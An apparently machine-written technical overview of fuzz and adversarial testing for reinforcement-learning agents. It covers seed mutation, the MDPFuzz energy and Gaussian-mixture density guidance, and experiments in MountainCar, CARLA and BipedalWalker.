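# Fuzz testing of reinforcement-learning agents: methods, failures found and simulators used

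## What does it mean to fuzz a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to train walking robots, simulated cars and programs that play video games. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, comes from software security, where it means repeatedly running a program on automatically generated inputs, many of them odd, until it fails.

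To fuzz a reinforcement-learning agent, a tester takes a trained agent, starts it in a simulator from thousands of slightly altered situations, and records those in which it hits another car, falls over or misses its goal. The agent's policy, the learned rule that maps what it observes to an action, stays fixed throughout. Most of the research is recent. In the literature review *Testing reinforcement learning systems* (2026), 57% of the papers date from 2023 and 2024.

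### The Markov decision process

Researchers in this field usually describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions taken one step at a time. It needs only a little notation:

- State, sₜ ∈ S: the situation at time step t, such as a car's position and speed.
- Action, aₜ ∈ A: what the agent does in that state, such as accelerating to the left.
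- Transition, T(s′ | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′.
- Reward, rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ): the number the agent receives for that action.
- Policy, π: S → A: the rule that picks an action in each state.
- Episode, s₀ → s₁ → … → sₙ: one run, from a starting state to an end state or a step limit.
- Trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …): the full record of states, actions and rewards in an episode.

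Some policies output a probability for each action instead of a single action, and the agent either samples an action from those probabilities or takes the most likely one.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. So once a tester has fixed the policy and the starting state, only chance can change what follows. In a deterministic simulator, the same start always gives the same trajectory, so anyone can replay a failure exactly.

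### The fuzzing loop

Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the history from there and reduce the many later tools to one common loop. In the mutation-based tools that now dominate, the loop runs like this:

1. The fuzzer holds a seed pool, a collection of well-formed inputs. For a program that opens images, the seeds might be a few image files.
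2. It picks a seed and mutates it, for instance by flipping a bit or deleting a byte. Many fuzzers give each seed a score, its energy, that sets how often the seed comes up for mutation.
3. It runs the program on the altered input.
4. It gathers feedback from the run, most often code coverage, meaning which parts of the program's code the run reached. An input that reaches new code joins the pool. The fuzzer throws the others away.
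5. A bug oracle, a rule for recognising failure, decides whether the run exposed a bug. The oracle of the earliest fuzzers only checked whether the program had crashed.

The fourth step lets the fuzzer make progress without analyzing the program's logic. It builds on an input that passes one check to find inputs that pass the next. *Peeling Off the Cocoon* (2026) describes code coverage as the most commonly used measure of how thorough such testing has been.

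Each part of the loop has a counterpart for an agent:

| Part of the loop | Ordinary program | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An input file or string | A starting state or scenario |
| Mutation | Flip bits, insert or delete bytes | Shift a position, a speed or the terrain slightly |
| Execution | One run of the program | One episode under the fixed policy |
| Feedback | Code coverage | Novelty of the states visited, often with the reward |
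| Oracle | Software crash or security violation | Collision, fall or missed goal |

The counterparts are not exact, most clearly in the case of code coverage. A typical policy network carries out the same arithmetic whatever state it receives, so a single episode may already run every line of its code. The states the agent visits do vary, however. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), which introduced an early fuzzer for such agents, therefore likens a new sequence of states to new code coverage.

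Software and agent fuzzers also differ in the inputs they use. A software fuzzer deliberately gives a program unexpected inputs, and it can include a malformed file because a sound program should reject it. But a simulated car that starts inside a wall has no good action available, so the tester learns nothing about the policy from its collision. Agent fuzzers therefore aim for solvable starting states, from which some policy could complete the task.

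The word "crash" also changes meaning. In *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) use it for a catastrophic outcome that depends on the setting, such as a car striking a pedestrian or a walking robot falling, while the simulator itself keeps running.

Fuzzing an agent is also much slower than fuzzing ordinary software. In *FuzzerGym*, Drozd and Wagner (2018) measured a software fuzzer at about 112,000 runs per second on libpng, an image library. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran random testing for twelve hours on each of several simulated tasks. It completed about 627,000 episodes of a toy task called MountainCar, or some 15 per second, but only 2,377 in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, or roughly one every 18 seconds. A software fuzzer can waste nearly all its runs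 and still be useful, but a tester working in CARLA has too few runs for that, which is a large part of why researchers have put so much effort into choosing the next starting state well.

### A worked example: MountainCar

MountainCar is simple enough to work through by hand. A car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. The rules below come from the *Mountain Car* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated tasks.

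The state consists of the car's position x and its velocity v. The action a is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (engine off) or 2 (accelerate right). At each step the simulator computes

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.001 (aₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

The cosine term is the pull of the slope. It is zero at the valley floor, x ≈ −0.5236, and 2.5 times as strong as the engine on the steepest part of the right-hand hill. Each step gives a reward of −1. The episode ends when x reaches 0.5 or after 200 steps, so a car that fails to get there scores −200. An ordinary episode starts with the car at rest, at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4.

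The policy in this example is a hand-written rule instead of a trained network. It accelerates in whichever direction the car is already moving, but leaves the engine off while the speed is below 0.0001. Rocking the car back and forth this way is the right idea, and the cut-off looks harmless.

Suppose the fuzzer's first seed is x = −0.526. The car is at rest, so the engine stays off, and the slope alone gives it a velocity of −0.0025 cos(−1.578) ≈ 0.000018. It creeps to the right, and after six steps its speed passes 0.0001 and the engine comes on. The car climbs to about x = −0.24, rolls back to the left-hand wall at −1.2, and then gains enough speed on the way down to pass 0.5 after roughly 125 steps in total. The oracle detects no crash, and the seed stays in the pool.

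The fuzzer shifts the start by 0.001, to −0.525. This is nearer the valley floor, where the slope is gentler, and the engine takes twelve steps to come on instead of six. The car still reaches the flag, but about six steps later than before. A fuzzer guided by low reward keeps this start as a new seed because the score has moved closer to failure. If the start is shifted the other way, to −0.529, the car passes through almost the same states and reaches the flag slightly sooner, so the fuzzer discards that start.

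Shifting the new seed by another 0.001 gives a starting position of −0.524. From there, the slope never brings the car above a speed of about 0.000035, so the engine never starts. The car stays within a thousandth of a unit of the valley floor until step 200, and the oracle records a crash. The start is solvable, since a policy that accelerated from the first step and then rocked as before would reach the flag with plenty of time left. The fault therefore lies in the policy, specifically its cut-off.

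Real tests work the same way, but the agent is a neural network. On MountainCar, Kang and colleagues tested a deep Q-network, a network that estimates the future reward of each action, with about 134,000 adjustable weights. They began with 10,000 seeds and mutated only the starting position, keeping the starting velocity fixed to avoid invalid cases. The agent failed from 1.1% of random starts. The hand-written rule fails at a similar rate, leaving the car stuck at the bottom from a little over 1% of the ordinary range of starts.

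### Why average reward can hide rare failures

Developers commonly judge a trained agent by its average reward over ordinary episodes. Hugging Face's *DQN Agent playing MountainCar-v0*, the description of a downloadable agent, gives a typical figure, a mean reward of −103.40 ± 7.49. If 1.1% of such an agent's episodes ended in failure at −200 and the rest averaged −103.40, the mean would fall to about −104.5, a change that few people would notice. A check of ten episodes would have about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

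A failure rate of 1% is easy to uncover by running a few hundred episodes, but much rarer failures take far more. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε ordinary episodes. For example, a carmaker that can tolerate one at-fault accident in 100 million miles must drive at least 100 million miles to show that it meets that standard.

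Uesato and colleagues found the same problem in simulation, with an agent that had to keep a humanoid body standing. The typical trained agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting conditions at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary evaluation, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so a tester could not tell which of those 36 were more robust.

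Failures can be hard to detect not only because they are rare, but also because an episode can go badly wrong and still score well. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a driverless car that is rewarded for arriving early and can arrive earlier by running stop signs. They call this a functional fault, meaning that the agent enters a state that breaks a requirement, whatever its score. In a reward fault, by contrast, the agent earns too little reward. Averaging scores over more episodes won't reveal a functional fault that the reward doesn't penalise, so a fuzzer needs an oracle that checks the states themselves, though a fair one is hard to write.

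### Related methods

The terms "search-based testing" and "adversarial testing" often appear alongside "fuzzing". Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. It scores each test case by how close it seems to come to a failure, then uses a search procedure, often a genetic algorithm, to produce cases with better scores. In adversarial testing, a process chooses or alters what the agent encounters to make it fail, often using knowledge of the network's internal workings.

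These categories overlap. Zolfagharian and colleagues call their method search-based, while Kang and colleagues classify it as a fuzzer. Uesato and colleagues call their approach adversarial, though their adversary can only choose starting conditions that the agent could have encountered in training.

A more serious confusion is with work that uses reinforcement learning to fuzz ordinary software. In FuzzerGym, Drozd and Wagner trained an agent to choose the mutations that libFuzzer, a standard fuzzing tool, otherwise picks at random. The agent observes up to 4,096 bytes of the current test input and chooses a mutation, such as inserting a byte or shuffling several. Its reward is the number of lines of code that the run covers for the first time. With the agent, libFuzzer achieved better average coverage than it did alone on four of five benchmark programs. A neural network takes milliseconds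 to choose a mutation and a test run can take microseconds, so they let the fuzzer keep testing while the network computed.

When a tester fuzzes a reinforcement-learning agent, the learned policy is the thing under test, and the fuzzer may involve no reinforcement learning. Similar vocabulary appears in work where a learned agent tests ordinary software, so the two are easy to confuse. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) models software fuzzing as a Markov decision process, and *DeepGo* (2025) extends the idea with a learned policy that adjusts several of the fuzzer's settings at once, including which seed to use and where to mutate it. FuzzerGym, which runs on OpenAI Gym, also uses a learned agent to find bugs in ordinary software.

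## Which parts of an episode can a tester change?

In the MountainCar example, the fuzzer changed the car's starting position and left the rest of the episode alone. Most agent fuzzers work this way, but a tester can also intervene while the episode is running. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks for studying robustness, treat each time step as a short chain in which every link can go wrong. Slightly simplified, the chain is:

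s̃ₜ = Dₛ(sₜ), what the agent observes

aₜ = π(s̃ₜ), what the policy chooses

ãₜ = Dₐ(aₜ), what the simulator carries out

sₜ₊₁ ~ T′(· | sₜ, ãₜ), what happens next

Dₛ and Dₐ stand for disturbances to the observation and the action, and T′ for a transition rule that may differ from the training rule T. In an undisturbed episode Dₛ and Dₐ change nothing and T′ equals T. A tester therefore has these places to intervene:

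| What the tester changes | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions and speeds | s₀ | Tilt a balancing pole slightly further |
| Scenario layout | s₀ | Replace a stretch of flat ground with a pit |
| Physical parameters | T′ | Make gravity 10% stronger |
| Observations | Dₛ | Add noise to a speed reading |
| Actions | Dₐ | Turn the wheel hard left for one step |
| The running simulator | T′ | Bring in fog halfway along a route |
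| Other agents | T′ | Make the car in front brake |

### Starting positions and speeds

CartPole is a small task in which the agent balances a pole hinged to a moving cart. Its starting state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The fuzzer in *Learning from the Test* (2026) mutates a seed by adding a small random value to each number.

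Mutation operators vary by task. In LunarLander, the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) mutated the initial force on the craft, a pair of numbers between −1000 and 1000. They kept the terrain the same in every test, so only the force could change the outcome. They also tested Taxi, in which the agent collects a passenger on a grid and drops them at a destination. All values in Taxi are whole numbers, so the mutation changes a single value by one, which might start the taxi one cell further along.

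Pang and colleagues applied the same idea to a version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in which neural networks choose the turns. They mutated the starting positions and speeds of both planes. In Cooperative Navigation, a game where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, they mutated only the starting positions, and all three agents began at rest.

### Scenario layout

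In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground. The robot always starts from the same place, so testers mutate the ground. Mazouni and colleagues represent each landscape as a sequence of fifteen codes, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. A mutation changes at least one code at random. With four options for each code, there are just over a billion possible landscapes.

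Describing a CARLA scenario takes many more numbers. Kang and colleagues used 66 and mutated 63 of them. The 66 numbers set the start and end of the route, the weather, the initial state of the car under test and the positions of other vehicles. Pang and colleagues instead changed the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, including the one under test.

A change to the layout can have no effect on the agent. If a robot falls at the third obstacle, swapping the last one makes no difference, and a car on a distant street can be moved without affecting the drive. The fuzzer still has to spend simulation time on these episodes.

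### Physical parameters

Gravity, mass, friction and the shape of a robot's body usually stay constant through an episode, so a tester can set them beforehand. In their paper on the testing tool *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) give gravity, cart mass and pole length in CartPole as examples. Gu and colleagues describe lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. One of the eight disturbances in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) raises gravity to 110% of normal.

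A longer torso alters the result of every action, so a fall may only show that the agent never trained with that body. Whether such a fall counts against the policy depends on what the developer wanted the policy to handle. Failures from an unusual starting position are different, because the agent might have met that position in training.

### The case for changing only the start

Pang and colleagues mutate only the start of an episode, and one of their two reasons is to keep the episode coherent. Each state follows from the one before, so rearranging the traffic in the fiftieth frame creates a jump that ordinary driving wouldn't produce. A collision after such a jump may not be one that could happen on a real road.

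The other reason is that agents recover. Many earlier tests of neural networks checked single outputs. For example, DeepRoad, a 2018 method, generates rainy and snowy versions of a camera image and reports an error if the driving network's output changes (described in Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023). But a driving agent can correct its steering a fraction of a second later. Pang and colleagues took the agent that had won the camera-only track of a CARLA driving competition and, two seconds into a drive, forced its steering from almost straight (0.02) to a right turn (0.5). The car soon returned to normal, with its steering close to zero.

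To measure how often such errors end in a collision, they then ran the agent 1,000 times from random starts, for ten seconds or 100 frames each. In randomly chosen frames, they overrode its decision and turned the wheel fully left or right.

| Share of decisions forced | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11.5% |

With 1% of decisions forced, or one frame per run, none of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision, though this is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Even with half the decisions forced, nearly nine in ten runs had no collision.

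The experiment supports the claim about recovery, but it doesn't show that changing the start finds collisions more often. Pang and colleagues' fuzzer found 164 collisions in 3,587 mutated starts on the same agent, or 4.6%, which is a lower rate than when a quarter of the decisions were forced. Their argument for changing the start depends on realism. They call it unrealistic for a car to swing its wheel to one extreme or the other in every second frame, and the tester causes much of the trouble in such a run, whereas the policy makes every decision between a mutated start and a crash.

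### Observations

The coherence argument is strongest against a tester who edits the state mid-episode, and weaker against one who changes only what the agent observes. If a speed sensor reads 10% too high, each state of the car still follows from the last according to T. Sensors also fail on real roads, and a tester can't reproduce a failure halfway through a drive by changing only the starting position.

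A test that changes only the start of an episode can, in principle, reproduce some other disturbances too. Under the Markov assumption, a gust of wind that leaves a robot leaning is equivalent to starting the robot at that lean and speed. But the simulator has to accept such a start and the fuzzer has to mutate the right values. The usual BipedalWalker tests change only the ground, not the robot's lean or speed. A persistent sensor fault can't be reproduced this way even in principle, because it changes the policy's input in every later state.

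The simplest observation test adds random noise to what the agent observes. Gu and colleagues did this to agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially for agents that had trained without it. Developers who tested those agents only from unusual starts would have missed this weakness.

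More specific faults imitate broken equipment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect unfamiliar situations, includes a fault that starts partway through the episode and sets each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ, where σ is the severity. The BipedalWalker agent receives 24 readings, so at full severity about five would be left unchanged at any moment. Another fault shuffles some of the readings over time. Each reading still looks plausible on its own, but the combinations no longer fit how the robot moves.

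Random faults show how an agent copes with typical trouble. An observation attack looks for the worst moment and the worst error. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a car in TORCS, a racing simulator, as follows:

1. They trained a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. At each step of a drive, the model predicted where the car would be three steps later if nobody interfered, and where it would be after each of 200 alternative steering angles.
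3. They compared the predictions by the car's distance from the centre of the track. If no angle changed that distance by more than a set threshold, they left the car alone and tried again at the next step.
4. If one did, they computed a small change to the observation that would make the policy choose that angle.

With a well-chosen threshold, altering one observation was usually enough to make the car collide or lose control. The attack tended to come near a corner, where the car was already unstable. An earlier method, which attacked when the agent most strongly preferred one action over the others, had to attack about 80 of 400 steps for the same effect and often wasted attacks on straight road.

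Sun and colleagues also trained a second network to choose when to introduce errors and which ones. Its reward was the negative of the agent's, and the method needed no hand-written measure of danger. Altering one step was enough to cut the agent's reward sharply in Hopper, a one-legged robot, and five in HalfCheetah.

These results limit Pang and colleagues' claim. One forced frame in 100 never caused a collision in CARLA, while one altered step in an episode of about 400 could wreck a car in TORCS. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the simulators and policies differ, but the methods also differ, since Pang and colleagues chose their frames at random. Agents recover from most brief errors, but a badly timed one can still cause a crash. The TORCS attack provides little evidence of how often such an error would happen by accident, because it relies on a precisely calculated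 change to the observation that a failing sensor would rarely produce.

Gu and colleagues later found a similar gap between random and chosen errors with a cruder attacker, a large language model. They gave it a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and had it write a false state for the agent. On Ant, a four-legged robot, these false states reduced a PPO agent's performance more than uniform noise within the same limits. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500.

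Developers can also use chosen errors in training. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) uses a network to set the size of the errors, because random faults tend to prepare the vehicles for minor errors but leave them exposed to critical ones. The network receives every vehicle's observations and markers showing which vehicle will misperceive which neighbour.

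### Actions

Forced steering is an extreme example of changing the agent's actions. The milder tests in *The Informational Cost of Agency* add 1%, 3% or 4% noise to each action. *OOD-RL-Bench* simulates a stuck actuator. After a chosen moment, the simulator sometimes repeats an old action instead of carrying out the new one, and at full severity it repeats the old action until the episode ends. The log records both the command and the action carried out, so a tester can tell a bad decision from a good one that never took effect.

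Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, applied a wider set of faults to simulated robot arms. Their eight operators hide the target object from the camera, delete or swap words in the instruction, move an object, change its friction, override a gripper command, delay one arm, or make one arm release an object too early when handing it to the other. They tested two policies on six tasks. Both policies had learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, but a tester could apply the same faults to a reinforcement-learning agent.

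In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. In one, an arm released the object before the other arm was ready to take it, and the run still met the condition for success. An oracle that checked only for task completion would have passed all 82. It is less clear how many of the violations were the policies' fault. If the tester makes the gripper open early, the policy is responsible only for its response to the early release.

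### The running simulator and other agents

A tester can also change the environment while the agent acts, without tampering with the agent's inputs or outputs. Each test case is then a sequence of changes.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study in the CARLA driving simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. A neural driving system called TransFuser drove the route. At each step, a learned tester called MORLOT chose one of 17 small changes to the weather, a pedestrian or the car in front, such as raising that car's throttle by 0.1. Such a change has little effect unless the tester repeats it several times, and randomly chosen changes often cancel each other out.

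The original study found that MORLOT performed better than random changes. Giamattei and colleagues traced the advantage to a setting that had stopped the random tester from using the simulator's collision sensors. With the sensors on, they found no significant difference between the two. They then built a new tester, based on a deep Q-network, with the single objective of causing collisions with the car in front. It caused about twice as many collisions as random changes on two of three routes and fewer on the third.

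The collisions were much alike. The car in front stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, often after hitting something at the roadside, and TransFuser failed to avoid it. A tester who changed only the starting state could have parked a car in the same place, so mid-episode changes don't always expose a weakness that changes to the starting state would miss.

Other agents' actions matter more when the difficulty lies in their timing or in how they respond. Gu and colleagues added a second robot arm to a door-opening task to obstruct the first. Kang and colleagues' ARTS method turns a chosen share of a team's agents against the rest. Testers have to limit such opponents, because a strong enough one could make the task impossible for any policy.

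### Keeping mutations realistic

The simplest limit is a range. If a mutation pushes LunarLander's starting force past 1000, the fuzzer by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues clips it to 1000. Other limits come from knowledge of the task. Pang and colleagues kept every ACAS Xu aircraft below 1,100 feet per second, within the normal range for that system. In BipedalWalker, they made the first 20 frames flat so that the robot wouldn't fall immediately. They also put flat ground between hurdles so that a robot taking the best actions could get past them. In Cooperative Navigation, they chose starting positions that kept the agents from colliding at the start. For CARLA, they relied on the simulator to reject abnormal starts.

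These rules exclude impossible starts much better than improbable ones. A traffic layout can pass CARLA's check even if it almost never occurs on a road. The rules also don't guarantee that an agent can complete the task from a given start, so some testers check separately whether another policy can.

Limits can also be too strict. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues counted a car at rest on the valley floor as an invalid case. But the car can reach the goal from there, and this start is one of the few that expose the fault in the hand-written rule from the worked example.

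Changes during an episode need their own limits. *DeepQTest* (2023) used real weather data from San Francisco to keep the conditions in its driving tests believable. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) instead searched for the most likely failure. In its test, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing while the tester disturbs the random elements of the scene. The search favours a collision caused by slightly unlikely disturbances over one that requires a series of very unlikely ones, although this ranking depends on how accurately the tester estimates the likelihood of each disturbance.

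Tian and colleagues check each fault twice. Before a run, they confirm that the change makes sense for the task. Moving an object must leave a usable scene, and an early release requires a task in which one arm passes something to the other. After the run, they check the logs to see whether the fault happened. Otherwise, a tester could mistake a fault that never took effect for one that the policy handled safely. Of the 74 combinations of task, policy and fault that passed the first check, they obtained valid evidence for 63.

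## How does a fuzzer choose which starting state to try next?

Even with sensible limits on mutations, a tester can run only a tiny share of the possible starting states. MDPFuzz, the fuzzer by Pang and colleagues, is the usual reference point for choosing among them. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) lists several later fuzzers that build on it.

MDPFuzz treats both the policy and the simulator as black boxes. It needs no access to the network's weights or to the transition rule, only the sequence of states in each episode and the total reward. It works like this:

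1. Draw starting states at random for two hours. These form the seed pool.
2. Run an episode from each seed, and another from a slightly shifted copy of it. The difference in total reward gives the seed's energy.
3. Pick a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its energy.
4. Mutate it by adding small random noise, and check that the result is a permitted start. In CARLA the noise is a draw from a normal distribution added to the vehicles' positions. In BipedalWalker it is a small whole number added to the code for a type of ground.
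5. Run one episode from the mutated start.
6. If the oracle detects a crash, add the start to the list of failures.
7. If there was no crash, add the start to the pool when its total reward is lower than its parent's or when its sequence of states is unlike earlier ones. Measure the energy of each start added. Discard the rest.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 for twelve hours.

When a starting state leads to a crash, the fuzzer adds it to the list of failures instead of the pool, so it never mutates that state further. The state's parent stays in the pool, however, and can produce similar states that also lead to crashes.

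### Energy

The energy of a seed s₀ is an estimate of how sharply the total reward changes when the start moves a little:

E(s₀) = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

Here Δs is a small random shift and ‖Δs‖ is its Euclidean length. The total rewards from starting at s₀ and s₀ + Δs are r and r_Δ, respectively. The fuzzer picks seed k from a pool of N seeds with probability E_k / (E₁ + … + E_N).

The hand-written MountainCar rule shows the effect. An episode of 125 steps scores −125 and a failure −200. Suppose the pool holds three seeds and the fuzzer shifts each of them to the right by 0.001. The rewards are approximate:

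| Seed | Shifted start | r | r_Δ | Energy | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.529 | −0.528 | −122 | −123 | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| −0.526 | −0.525 | −125 | −131 | 6,000 | 7.9% |
| −0.525 | −0.524 | −131 | −200 | 69,000 | 90.8% |

About nine in ten of the next mutations would start from −0.525, right beside the region where the rule fails. But that share depends on which way the fuzzer happened to shift the seed. If it had shifted the seed left, to −0.526, the seed's energy would have been only 6,000 and its chance of selection 46%. One shift gives only a rough estimate of how the reward varies around a seed, especially when the state has dozens of dimensions and the shift is in a single direction.

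Randomness in the simulator adds more noise. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that other vehicles in CARLA choose their direction at junctions at random, and the tester can't control this. Two episodes from exactly the same start can therefore earn different rewards, and dividing the difference by a small shift magnifies it.

Energy also depends on the reward varying from one start to another. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives CartPole as a counterexample, because every successful episode there earns the same total reward. A CartPole seed has zero energy unless its shifted copy fails. If every seed has zero energy, the selection formula divides by zero, and the fuzzer needs another rule, such as picking seeds uniformly. Lin and colleagues see a wider problem with reward guidance, because a well-trained agent scores highly from almost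 every start, which makes the signal weakest for the agents whose failures are hardest to find.

### The density of a state sequence

The fuzzer uses energy to choose which seed to mutate. To decide whether to keep the mutated starting state, MDPFuzz also estimates the probability density of the sequence of states in the resulting episode. The density is high for sequences that resemble many earlier ones and low for unusual ones.

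The chain rule of probability splits the density of a sequence into one factor per step:

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀) · p(s₂ | s₀, s₁) · …

Under the Markov assumption, the next state depends only on the present one, so each factor after the first shortens to p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ). A conditional density equals the density of the pair divided by the density of the single state, which gives

p(s₀, s₁, …, s_M) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ) ]

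with t running from 0 to M − 1.

Suppose a car has only two states, left lane and right lane. In earlier episodes it was in the left lane 40% of the time, and in 2% of consecutive pairs of states it moved from left to right. A move to the right then contributes a factor of 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05, while staying in the left lane contributes 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. An episode with several unusual moves therefore has a low density.

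The formula lets the fuzzer estimate densities over fewer numbers. In the CARLA test, Pang and colleagues recorded 100 states per episode and 17 numbers per state. A density over whole episodes would cover 1,700 numbers, far too many to estimate from a few thousand episodes. With the product of ratios, the fuzzer needs only two densities, one over the 17 numbers in a single state and one over the 34 in a pair of states. The same two densities work for episodes of any length.

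The derivation is exact only if each recorded state includes everything that affects the next one. In CARLA, the recorded state is 17 numbers, which can't describe the positions of 100 vehicles, so the result is an approximation. Two episodes can have similar densities even if the traffic around the car was different.

### Gaussian mixture models

MDPFuzz estimates each of the two densities with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell curves:

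p(x) = φ₁ N(x | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + φ_K N(x | μ_K, Σ_K)

Each curve N has a centre μ and a covariance Σ, which sets its width and tilt. The weights φ add up to 1. A mixture for a car's speed might have one narrow curve near zero, for waiting in traffic, and a wider one around its cruising speed. With enough curves, a mixture can approximate any smooth density. Pang and colleagues used ten curves to balance accuracy against computing time, and set the threshold τ for an unfamiliar sequence at 0.01.

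Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than 1, so long products can become extremely small or large. The product of 99 ratios is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9, and about 12,500 if each is 1.1. A modest difference at each step therefore puts two episodes on opposite sides of any reasonable threshold. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to zero or infinity, and that raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 made little difference to the number of failures found. In practice the density sorts episodes into familiar and unfamiliar, but gives little indication of degrees of novelty in between.

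### Updating the mixtures with DynEM

The standard way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation (EM). EM calculates the probability that each curve produced each stored data point, then moves and reshapes the curves to fit the points they probably produced. It repeats both steps until the curves settle. If the fuzzer refitted the mixtures this way after every test, it would have to go through all the recorded states each time, and a twelve-hour run in CARLA produces more than 300,000 of them.

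Pang and colleagues avoid this with a method they call DynEM, for dynamic expectation-maximisation. It adapts an algorithm by Cappé and Moulines (2007), in *Online EM Algorithm for Latent Data Models*, that uses each observation once and doesn't need to store it. For each curve k, the method keeps three running averages and updates them with every new observation x:

A_k ← (1 − γ) A_k + γ w_k

B_k ← (1 − γ) B_k + γ w_k x

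C_k ← (1 − γ) C_k + γ w_k x xᵀ

The step size γ is 0.01, and w_k is the probability that curve k produced x. These averages are enough to recover the whole curve. Its weight is A_k, its centre is μ_k = B_k / A_k, and its covariance is C_k / A_k − μ_k μ_kᵀ. (The pseudo-code by Pang and colleagues omits the division that turns w_k into a probability. The version here follows Cappé and Moulines.)

For example, a curve for speed with A = 0.5, B = 5 and C = 52 has a centre of 10 and a variance of 104 − 100 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. A new speed of 14 arrives, and there is a 0.8 probability that this curve produced it. The averages become 0.503, 5.062 and 53.048. The centre moves to 10.06 and the standard deviation grows to 2.05, without the fuzzer looking at any older data.

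Pang and colleagues illustrate the effect on a whole episode. A mutated start leads to a sequence with density 0.008, below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps the start and updates the mixtures. The same sequence then has density 0.048. Later sequences that closely resemble it will also score about 0.048, so the fuzzer will no longer count them as new and will discard their starts unless they lower the reward.

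It can become new again, however, because the mixtures use a fixed step size, which steadily reduces the weight of older data. Each update multiplies the old averages by 0.99, and the published method makes one update for every state in an unfamiliar episode. After one such episode of 100 states, the earlier data keep about 37% of their weight, and after five, less than 1%. The mixtures then mostly describe the last few unfamiliar episodes instead of the whole test. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the released code works differently. It updates the single-state mixture with only the first state of an episode and the pair mixture with 10% of the states, but its step size is 0.1 instead of 0.01. After an episode of 100 states, the earlier data keep about 90% of their weight in the single-state mixture but only about 35% in the pair mixture.

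Pang and colleagues justify DynEM on the grounds that it is equivalent to ordinary EM in the long run, but the proof by Cappé and Moulines doesn't cover DynEM. The proof requires independent observations and a step size that shrinks over time, for example in proportion to 1/n. Consecutive states of a driving car are far from independent, and DynEM's step size, γ, stays at 0.01. The missing guarantee matters less for fuzzing than for statistical estimation, because a fuzzer only has to separate familiar episodes from unfamiliar ones.

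### What the estimate costs

The obvious alternative is to store every sequence and measure the distance from the new one to each of them. Pang and colleagues timed both methods on the CARLA data:

| Stored sequences | Pairwise distances | Density estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.31 s | 0.25 s |
| 500 | 26.10 s | 0.25 s |
| 1,000 | 54.19 s | 0.25 s |
| 3,000 | 156.87 s | 0.25 s |

The fuzzer completed about 3,477 mutations in twelve hours, or one every 12 seconds. With 1,000 stored sequences, comparing distances would take more than four times as long as the rest of the test, whereas an extra quarter of a second would make little difference.

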